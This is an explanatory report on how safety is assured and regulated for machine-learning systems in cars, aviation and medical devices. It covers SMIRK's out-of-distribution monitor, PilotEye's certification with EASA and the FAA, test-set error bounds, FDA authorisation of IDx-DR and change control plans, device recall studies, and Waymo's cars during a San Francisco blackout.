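The monitor worked as designed when it rejected a construction worker, a pedestrian unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", but a system can handle an unfamiliar situation well or a familiar one badly. The review separates inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the training data failed to cover. SMIRK's list of expected pedestrians included road workers, so the sensible response is to add them to the training data.

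Hodge and colleagues also warn against using a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. If a detector is right 99% of the time, the 1% it gets wrong may be the cases that cause harm. They want developers to set measurable targets for false alarms and detections at the start, and to work out what the whole system will do when an alarm occurs. For SMIRK, that analysis would have to include what happens when the monitor rejects a pedestrian.

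A detector's test results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar objects the testers choose. SMIRK's monitor rejected every pyramid and cube in verification, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deer or a road sign. According to the review, objects that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect, and researchers have done little to verify detectors in safety-critical uses.

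These detectors are still useful during development, when they can reveal gaps in the data, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker. In operation, a rising number of alarms can indicate that conditions have changed and the model may need retraining. A safety case can reasonably cite a tested detector as evidence that the system will detect some kinds of change. It needs separate evidence that the system then responds safely, and that it is also safe when no alarm sounds.

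### Independent challenge

The SMIRK group wrote the requirements, the software and the safety case, so it had an interest in concluding that the system was safe. Three of the paper's authors decided in an online meeting that SMIRK had passed its tests for missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The completed arguments in the appendix are also thin. Each consists of a diagram adapted from York's template, an explanation of the diagram and a list of documents, so the reader has to judge whether those documents are good enough.

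The group took some sensible precautions. Infotiv's engineers tested a model they had not developed, York's researchers ran a workshop on how to apply AMLAS, and the safety case went through academic peer review. But Infotiv was part of the same project, and peer reviewers don't normally rerun the tests. AMLAS says only that independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is. For a product on public roads, that should mean an assessor from outside the project whose job is to look for faults.

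Borg and colleagues' best answer to this objection is that they published the safety case. Outsiders can compare each requirement with its test and recalculate the results for each group of pedestrians, which few commercial safety cases would allow. These checks are enough to find both the mismatched limit and the high miss rate for the construction worker.

Working openly was difficult because the companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest legal liability. To keep the project going, the group removed most records of which company had contributed what. Outsiders can see changes to SMIRK's files on GitHub but often can't tell which organisation made them or check that the person responsible was competent. The group acknowledges that this weakens its work.

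Other researchers have started to build on SMIRK. *PCICF* (2025) adds groups of pedestrians to SMIRK's dataset, because scenes with one person don't represent a busy city junction. This doesn't count against the original safety case, which covers only one pedestrian at a time, but anyone who wanted to use SMIRK in a city would have to return to the scoping stage because the restriction also affects the design. The developers made rejections permanent because only one object would be in view at a time. With two people crossing, SMIRK would also have to track which one it had rejected.

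## An aircraft-spotting camera system seeking approval from EASA and the FAA

PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, needs approval from EASA and the FAA, whereas SMIRK's developers had to convince only themselves and their peer reviewers. Avidyne, a US avionics maker, applied for approval in December 2021. As of early December 2026, neither regulator appears to have granted it.

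Avidyne provides PilotEye's hardware, and the Swiss company Daedalean provides its neural networks. The cameras look for traffic that radio-based systems miss, such as gliders and drones without transponders, and a cockpit display shows the pilot what they find. PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles, according to Aerospace Testing International. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, that would give the pilot about 27 seconds of warning. The networks are frozen, and the pilot makes every decision. This puts PilotEye in Level 1 of EASA's three levels of AI, which covers assistance to humans. Level 2 covers collaboration between human and machine, and Level 3 covers machines that decide and act independently.

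### Two audits out of four

Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* explains that EASA is validating the work at the same time. The companies are aiming for DAL-C, the middle of aviation's five design assurance levels.

Regulators usually review airborne software in four audits, covering planning, development, verification and final compliance. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article from June 2025, reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of them. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* gave the same count in October 2025, with the third due to start that summer. The regulators had therefore probably reviewed the plans and the development work, but had not finished reviewing the test evidence.

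The companies have missed every target date they announced. In May 2023 Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, still expected certification that year, though he warned that the system's novelty made the date uncertain. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick) gives the next target as the end of 2024 or early 2025. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that he was aiming for the end of 2025.

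In January 2026 the defence manufacturer Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) said the civil work would continue. It also called Daedalean's technology "certified" but did not name a certificate.

The delay is weak evidence about whether PilotEye is safe. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tested the new certification concepts in practice before this project, so the regulators have been working out the method while applying it.

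### From a V to a W

Much of that method came from two joint projects between Daedalean and EASA. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a landing-guidance system as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a traffic detector, the same kind of system as PilotEye. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) is the public report on the second project. The projects developed what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a model's data, training and generalisation, which is its ability to perform well on inputs it was not trained on.

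Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, checking each level against the matching requirements on the left. For neural networks, the joint projects turned the V into a W. The first half ends with tests of the trained model, and the second half ends with tests of the version that will run on the aircraft.

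| Stage | What engineers do | What they record | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Separate the requirements for data from those for software and hardware | Operating conditions and performance targets | The requirements are complete and correct |
| Data management | Collect and label images; divide them into training, validation and test sets | Where each image and label came from | Labels are accurate and images cover the operating conditions |
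| Learning process management | Choose candidate designs, error measures and targets | These choices, before training starts | Meeting the targets would give the system what it needs |
| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation set | Settings, random seeds, and the purpose and result of each experiment | No test image entered training, and the targets stayed the same |
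| Learning process verification | Run the chosen model on the test set | The spread of errors and the worst cases | The model generalises and has no systematic errors |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Every conversion and optimisation | The software and hardware that run it meet the ordinary standards |
| Inference model verification | Repeat the tests on the converted model | Accuracy, speed and memory use | The model's properties survived the conversion |
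| Independent data and learning verification | Review the records of the whole process | Findings and their resolution | Engineers used the data correctly, and the data match the requirements |
| Requirements verification | Test the finished item | Results linked to requirements | It meets each requirement in normal and abnormal conditions |

Engineers repeatedly check validation scores and keep the models that do well, so those scores gradually come to overstate performance. The test set serves the same purpose as Xwing's certification dataset and is not used in development. If training goes badly, engineers may collect more data, but they must then show that doing so has not compromised the final test.

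### A trial on runway landings

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the FAA, gives the fullest public account of the process in use. Balduzzi and colleagues worked for Daedalean, so this is the developer's own account, although FAA staff joined the test flights.

The landing system uses two networks. The first finds the runway in a 12-megapixel camera image, and the second uses a small crop of that image to estimate six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its sides. Ordinary code combines these numbers with the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position, then smooths the result over time. This division of work is sensible because the display can draw the estimated outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the recorded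 width is right, the position will be right, regardless of how the network produced its estimates.

People labelled more than 200,000 real images by hand, taking about 20 seconds on each. The development team inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it. Daedalean stored every file permanently with its hash and the hashes of the files it came from, so engineers could trace a model back to the original flight recordings. But the hashes were MD5, which can't rule out forgery.

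Daedalean left a test set out of the study because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The study used validation images from several sources instead. This table shows the results for one of the six numbers at one point during training.

| Validation images | Median error in locating the runway's near end | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
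|---|---|---|
| Random images held back from training flights | 1.6 pixels | 76% |
| Whole landings held back, Buochs | 1.1 pixels | 80% |
| Whole landings held back, Florida | 1.8 pixels | 63% |
| Whole landings held back, Brno | 5.8 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 27% |

The first row doesn't test new conditions well, because those images came from the same flights as the training images. The last row is more informative because it covers new runways, where the network was much less accurate and also overconfident. If the network had predicted its own uncertainty correctly, about 68% of errors would have fallen within one standard deviation, but fewer did. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the runways it trained on and needed more work.

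They also looked at the images with the largest errors. Some showed very distant or very close runways, and at least one was mislabeled, and the network's estimate was correct. To see what the network relied on, they blurred one small square of an image at a time and measured how far the estimated position moved. The estimate depended mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, which is reassuring.

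The test flights took place in Florida on 31 March 2021 and included 18 approaches. On one runway that was not in the network's training data, the system gave good guidance on two approaches out of four. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was high, so it gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. Daedalean had designed a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs but had not finished it, so it was off that day.

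### Why engineers verify the model twice

Engineers train a network on powerful processors with uncertified software, but the version that flies must run in real time on equipment that meets aviation standards. To move the network to that equipment, they convert it to another format and may merge operations, remove weights or quantise them, any of which can change the output. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move.

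If engineers tested only the flight version, they would have to guess at the cause of a failure. Suppose the flight version missed 3% of aircraft. If the trained model had missed 1% of the aircraft in the same images, the conversion would be the likely cause of the extra misses. If the trained model had also missed 3%, the engineers would need to go back to the data or the training. Testing the trained model first also lets them find problems where retraining is easiest.

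The later test matters more for certification because it concerns the product that flies. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this test also makes proving all the training software correct less important, since engineers can apply the statistical guarantee directly to the flight version.

On the Florida flights, the onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. During sharp turns, the system lost the runway and took a few seconds to find it again. Tests of the trained model on stored images would not have revealed this problem. The study never completed the later test on production equipment, because the aircraft carried a commercial graphics processor and experimental software that Daedalean had not written to meet DO-178C.

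### What a test set can guarantee

A generalisation bound limits, with a stated level of confidence, how far a model's error rate in use can be from its error rate in development or testing. Bounds based on the complexity of the model or the way it was trained are usually too weak to help with large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an image-recognition case in which the theory guaranteed little more than 5% accuracy, while the measured accuracy was 65%.

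Other bounds need only the test results. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images and ε is the margin. For 99.9999% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal one in a million. With 10,000 images, the margin is

ε = √(ln 2,000,000 / 20,000) = √(14.5 / 20,000) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. If the network gets 1% of the test images wrong, engineers can be very confident that its true error rate is below 3.7%. For a margin of 0.1 points, they need 14.5 / (2 × 0.001²), or about 7.3 million images. At 20 seconds each, labelling them would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

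The 99.9999% confidence level concerns the risk of having drawn a misleading test set, not how often the network is right. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a higher bound on the error rate than necessary when errors are rare. If the network made no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, an exact calculation would put its true error rate below about 0.14% at the same confidence.

Engineers can compare a few finished models on the same test set with only a slightly larger margin. With ten models, it grows from 2.7 to 2.9 points. But if they look at the test results and then retrain, the formula no longer applies.

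The landing study used a different bound, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve and limits the average error instead of the error rate. It calculated the margin for a million test images, although it had at most about 12,000 validation images, and "optimistically" assumed that a million would have given the same results. With the images it had, the margin would have been at least nine times as wide. The study also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased. It explains both choices openly, but the second is hard to accept in a guarantee about new runways, since it removes the case that most needed testing. The study's figures illustrate the method and should not count as evidence that the system was ready.

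Even a tight error margin per image would not be enough to show that the whole system is safe. At six images a second, an error rate of 0.1% means about 22 wrong images an hour, while the DAL-C target is roughly one major failure in 100,000 hours. The rest of the system has to close that gap, for instance by waiting for several detections in a row and ignoring brief interruptions.

### Why flight video breaks the assumption

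Hoeffding's inequality requires test images that are independent of one another and come from the same conditions as real operation. Flight video does not meet the first requirement, because errors cluster in neighbouring frames. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in the landing system stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames.

Collecting a million images would take an estimated 46 hours of flight. How useful the images are depends on what counts as an independent test.

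| Unit counted as independent | Number in 46 hours | Margin at 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame | 1,000,000 | 0.27 points |
| One frame every 3 seconds | about 56,000 | 1.1 points |
| One 90-second landing approach | about 1,900 | 6.3 points |

The middle row is approximate, since errors more than three seconds apart may still be related. Counting frames is wrong because a camera running at 30 frames a second would collect the million images in nine hours, and the formula would give the same 0.27 points for a fifth of the flying. Counting approaches is safer because the frames in one approach share the same runway, weather and sun. Even approaches are not fully independent when many of them use the same runway. The study's images came from 14 airports, and 25 of the training approaches were to a single runway in Florida.

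The same problem applies to traffic detection. By May 2023 Daedalean had gathered 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters with other aircraft, according to Aerospace Testing International. Even if it had kept every image for testing, the margin would be 0.25 points if each image counted as a separate sample, but 3.2 points if each encounter did.

These encounters also differ from real operation. A second aircraft flew as the target, so the crews presumably knew that they would meet, whereas a pilot who needs PilotEye may meet a glider coming out from behind a cloud. More arranged encounters would help estimate the error rate for such encounters more precisely, but the rate in real operation could be different. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean was flying in different regions of Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. That should improve coverage considerably, but the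 flights may still not sample each condition as often as pilots meet it.

Correlated errors also affect the safeguards around the network. Suppose the detector misses a runway in 10% of frames, and the tracking software gives up after ten misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that if the misses were independent, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes would be about one in six million. But if the same misses came in three-second runs, five minutes would contain about ten runs of 18 misses, each long enough to make the software give up. The three-second figure comes from the other network, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a system with the same error rate can be very reliable or useless depending on whether its errors are correlated.

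Engineers can deal with part of this by keeping whole runways or regions out of the training data, counting encounters instead of frames, and including correlation in their simulations. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete safety assessment would have to account for correlation. Regulators should first ask how many separate encounters a test set contains, and then how many images.

### From joint studies to proposed rules

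EASA said after the first project that the W-shaped cycle would be key to certifying machine learning. By the time the second project ended, EASA (2021) had used findings from both in its first guidance for Level 1 systems, which it released for consultation in April 2021. EASA calls such guidance a concept paper and uses it to tell applicants what it expects before formal rules exist. Issue 2 added Level 2 in 2024, and EASA proposed Issue 3 in June 2026.

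In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance to rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that also helps align aviation with the EU's AI Act. The notice is a consultation text and is not binding. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods the regulator agrees in advance to accept. If adopted, these would remove much of the uncertainty for a company like Avidyne about what evidence to produce.

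A joint industry committee of EUROCAE and SAE is writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The draft covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. That includes PilotEye's networks but excludes systems that keep learning in flight or learn by trial and error.

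Those limits make sense because a model that changed in flight would be unverified, and engineers can't measure an error rate without agreed right answers. But the limits exclude many systems that companies may want to put in aircraft.

The standard is also late. In November 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022, but it was still a draft in 2026. Until it is finished, each applicant has to work out many of the details with the regulators separately, as Avidyne and Daedalean have had to.

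### The FAA's approach

The FAA has relied more on its existing certification process and on individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. The FAA also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that learn during operation. PilotEye has finished learning, and because a pilot is still in charge, it is a reasonable early case.

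Balduzzi and colleagues conducted the landing study partly to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules. They compared the process with the objectives of DO-178C and proposed a separate certification plan for the learning aspects. The FAA published the report as research and did not adopt it as policy.

The FAA and NASA are also considering an approach that starts from the finished product, according to Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. An applicant would argue that the product has three "overarching properties":

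| Property | What the applicant has to show | In the valve example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is what people actually need | The limit of 8 bar should have been 6 |
| Correctness | The product does what the specification says in foreseeable conditions | The valve closes above the stated limit |
| Innocuity | Anything the specification did not call for does no unacceptable harm | Line 230 holds the valve open without a requirement |

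Paul and colleagues, who include engineers at GE Aerospace, tried this on an imaginary system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed DAL A, the most demanding grade, after an earlier example at DAL D. They report that the approach is promising but needs more work to be robust and practical.

The two approaches could work together, since records from the W-shaped process would be natural evidence for correctness. EASA's list of activities makes it easier for an applicant to know what to do. The FAA research gives the applicant more freedom in choosing evidence, but less idea in advance whether an assessor will accept the argument.

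Innocuity is probably the hardest property to show for a neural network. Tracing exposed line 230, but it can't do the same for a network's weights, so the applicant has to argue that the rest of the system makes unexpected outputs harmless. At Level 1, that argument depends heavily on the pilot, who can ignore a false alarm and still look out of the window for an aircraft that PilotEye misses. The argument weakens if pilots start to trust the display and look out less, as happened with Uber's test operators.

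## Medical devices approved on trial results and updated under a plan agreed in advance

PilotEye has been under review for almost five years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took about three months to authorise IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA received the application on 12 January 2018 and granted it that April. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The comparison makes the FDA look slightly faster than it was, because the agency had already advised on the design of the trial behind the application.

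Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness and is easiest to treat early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Staff at an ordinary clinic can photograph a patient's eyes, and within seconds the IDx-DR software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of IDx-DR. Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took a second set, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded the second set without seeing IDx-DR's results, and their majority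 verdict counted as the correct diagnosis.

For 819 participants, both IDx-DR and the readers produced a usable result.

| Readers' verdict | IDx-DR reported disease | IDx-DR reported no disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no disease (621) | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system detects, was therefore 87.4%. Specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, was 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, which also corrects the specificity for extra high-risk patients recruited partway through. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 patients with sight-threatening disease.

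Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. That may still be good enough, since ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly in earlier studies detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

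An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. There, the experts graded the same images that the software saw, so disease outside the images couldn't count as a miss, and the photographs weren't taken by beginners. The ten-point drop is a strong reason to test a device where people will use it.

The trial provides weaker evidence about differences between groups. It found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, far too few to reveal an effect. Another 73 participants completed the trial without a usable result, including about 13% of the Black participants and 6% of everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race in this outcome, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests that chance alone would produce such a gap in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. The readers' grading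 was missing in more than half of the 73 cases, so the software was not necessarily at fault.

### What the trial replaced

IDx-DR is less opaque than many neural networks. It has separate detectors for the signs doctors look for, such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another trained algorithm combines their outputs. A doctor can understand this structure, but nobody can read the rule a detector uses to recognise a haemorrhage. The FDA could accept this because the trial measured how often the whole system was right.

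The measurement itself depended on process evidence. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began, then held the images and results where IDx, the maker, could not reach them. A second firm monitored the clinics. IDx paid for the study, so without these arrangements a sceptic could reasonably ask whether it had adjusted the software or dropped unfavourable cases. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* also lists a hazard analysis, software requirements and design documents among the material IDx submitted. The trial made up for the missing trace from a requirement to a readable rule, but it did not remove the need to know which version the clinics had tested or who could have changed it.

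A device's trial results are tied to the conditions of the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later comparison with ophthalmologists' examinations, reports that the system's sensitivity and specificity both fell once patients with missing or unreadable images were included.

### A plan for changes

When a maker retrains its model, the original trial has not tested the new version. Traditionally, the maker submits another application. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the maker ran the new software on data from the original trial and got almost the same accuracy, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the public record. The maker of EyeArt, a competing system, had to submit a new application to add a second camera. The test used 1,310 eyes, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*, and the review took 226 days, according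 to another Innolitics record.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer ask permission for specific future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts.

The description of modifications lists each change. Every change must be specific and testable and must keep the device within its intended use. The description also states how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every clinic will get the same version. The modification protocol sets out the methods for each change, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. A traceability table links every change to its methods. The impact assessment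 covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Suppose the maker of a retinal device wants to support a new camera. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model for other colour retinal cameras with a 45° view and at least 2 megapixels; same patients and purpose; same version for every clinic |
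| Protocol: data | Photograph each patient with both cameras; three readers grade the eyes; test patients come from clinics that supplied no training images |
| Protocol: retraining | Adjust the weights and keep the network's design |
| Protocol: performance | Sensitivity and specificity at most 5 points below the original version's, with 95% confidence |
| Protocol: update | Technicians install the new version; the instructions name the new camera; clinics can return to the old version |
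| Impact assessment | The new camera's colours could hide small haemorrhages, and retraining could make results on the old camera worse, so test both |

The test includes 400 patients with disease. The original model with the old camera detects 352 of them, and the retrained model with the new camera detects 348. Their results differ for 20 patients, of whom the original alone detects 12 and the new version alone detects 8. Sensitivity falls by 4/400, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of √(20 − 4²/400) / 400, or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.2. A loss of 3.2 points is within the limit of 5, so the new version passes on sensitivity. The maker then repeats the calculation for specificity and for the old camera.

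The FDA wants makers to compare each new version of a device with the original as well as with the version it replaces. Otherwise a device could lose 3 points in each of four updates and end up 12 points worse, even though every update passed.

If the new version fails, the protocol requires the maker to record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An auditor should look closely at any use of that exception, since a borderline model will eventually pass if the maker keeps retesting it.

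The records of a successful update should identify the old and new versions, the training and test data, the readers' grades, the results, the people who approved the change and the notice sent to clinics. The 2024 guidance cites a rule that makers keep such records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. These records matter more than usual because the FDA doesn't review the test before the update goes out. The maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. In effect, the FDA reviews the process for making updates instead of each updated device.

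The limits on planned changes are fairly strict. In one of the FDA's examples, a plan for skin-lesion software covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another, the plan allows the change, but the maker needs a new application because it has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. The FDA is more flexible about timing and will consider automatic and even continuous updates, whereas aviation's draft standard covers only frozen models.

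### A real update to a lung-disease detector

Fibresolve analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, updated it under an authorised plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company, report the test of the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those details are missing.

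The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) | Minimum for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | 30%, and less than 10 points worse |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | 80%, and less than 10 points worse |

Version 2 passed easily, although its gain in sensitivity amounts to detecting three more patients. The 10-point margin is generous, because version 2 could have missed almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detects and still stayed within it.

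The choice of patients is a bigger concern. None of them were in the training data, but the evidence for authorising version 1 came from the same group. The company therefore knew the results from version 1 before it tested version 2, and they could have influenced the new design. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. Testing on new patients would have provided stronger evidence.

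### Current guidance and use

The FDA updated its December 2024 guidance in August 2025. The new version is final and remains a set of recommendations. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of the companion guidance on managing a device throughout its life. The draft covers risk assessment, data management and validation and, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, monitoring for data drift once a device is in use. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) still described it as a draft in November 2026. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, behind higher priorities. Makers that also sell in the EU have separate legal duties there.

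Most devices do not have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, had one. The sample is incomplete, since Alshahrani counts 235 authorisations for that year. The share may also have risen since the guidance became final, but new devices still reach the market without a plan. According to its FDA record, iPredict-DR, a retinopathy detector cleared in July 2026, has no authorised plan.

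### Recalls and missing evidence

IDx-DR's trial is unusual among devices on the FDA's list. IDx-DR went through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. Of the 1,614 authorisations that Alshahrani counted up to June 2026, only 40 came through that route, while 96% came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 510(k) route doesn't necessarily require a trial on patients.

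Two studies tested whether devices with less evidence are recalled more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, with 43% of the recalls coming within a year of clearance. After they adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

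*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. Its raw figures agree with those of Lee and colleagues.

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

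But the difference shrank when they accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap. Whether the device included hardware was a better predictor. Makers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, which may explain part of their stronger result. The link between missing studies and recalls is therefore plausible but unproven. Recalls are also a poor measure of a model's accuracy, because they include physical faults and depend on somebody noticing a problem.

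In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of every AI medical device authorised up to December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would feel, such as survival or serious illness. Their search relied on trial numbers in FDA summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Their standard is also demanding enough to exclude the IDx-DR trial, which measured agreement with expert readers rather than whether fewer people lost their sight.

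Public summaries often leave out details about the test patients too. Among the 168 devices from 2024, the summaries reported patients' sex for 43% and their race or ethnicity for 15%. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital can't check whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

### Why an eye scan can have a trial

The IDx-DR trial could be small because the errors it had to measure were common. Its designers wanted at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system with 75% sensitivity, and at least an 85% chance of passing one with 85%. The number of diseased patients they needed was

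n = ((1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75))² ≈ 149

The values 1.96 and 1.04 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 2.5% and 85%. If the system had to miss no more than one diseased patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 diseased patients, and the system would have to detect the disease in all of them. With the same mix of patients as in 2017, the trial would need more than 12,000 participants, which is expensive but possible.

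Butler and Finelli's arithmetic rules out such a trial for catastrophic aircraft failures, which are limited to about one in a billion flight hours, and any change to the software would restart the count. A trial could be feasible in aviation with a less strict target. The target for PilotEye's grade is one failure in 100,000 hours, so the rule that gave 3,000 patients requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying continuously could log those hours in about four months, if they included enough of the encounters that matter.

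Eye scans also have the advantage that each patient is a separate test, unlike neighbouring frames of a flight video, and experts can establish the right answer without waiting for harm. A missed case can be caught at the next annual examination, whereas a collision cannot be undone. But this safeguard is limited because IDx-DR was built for people who often skip their eye examinations, and a patient it wrongly clears may have even less reason to book the next one.

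## Waymo's driverless fleet: rare events after deployment

The worst failures of a driverless car are too rare to study reliably in a trial before release, so much of the evidence about them has to come from use. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis that had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of 2025. Even so, its cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children that autumn, and a power failure in December left others stopped at dark traffic lights across San Francisco.

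### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request for confirmation to a remote-assistance agent, who answers questions but does not drive, and waits for the reply.

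This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that afternoon and evening. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. San Francisco's county transportation authority reports that somebody had to collect the car in at least 63 cases (SFCTA, 2026).

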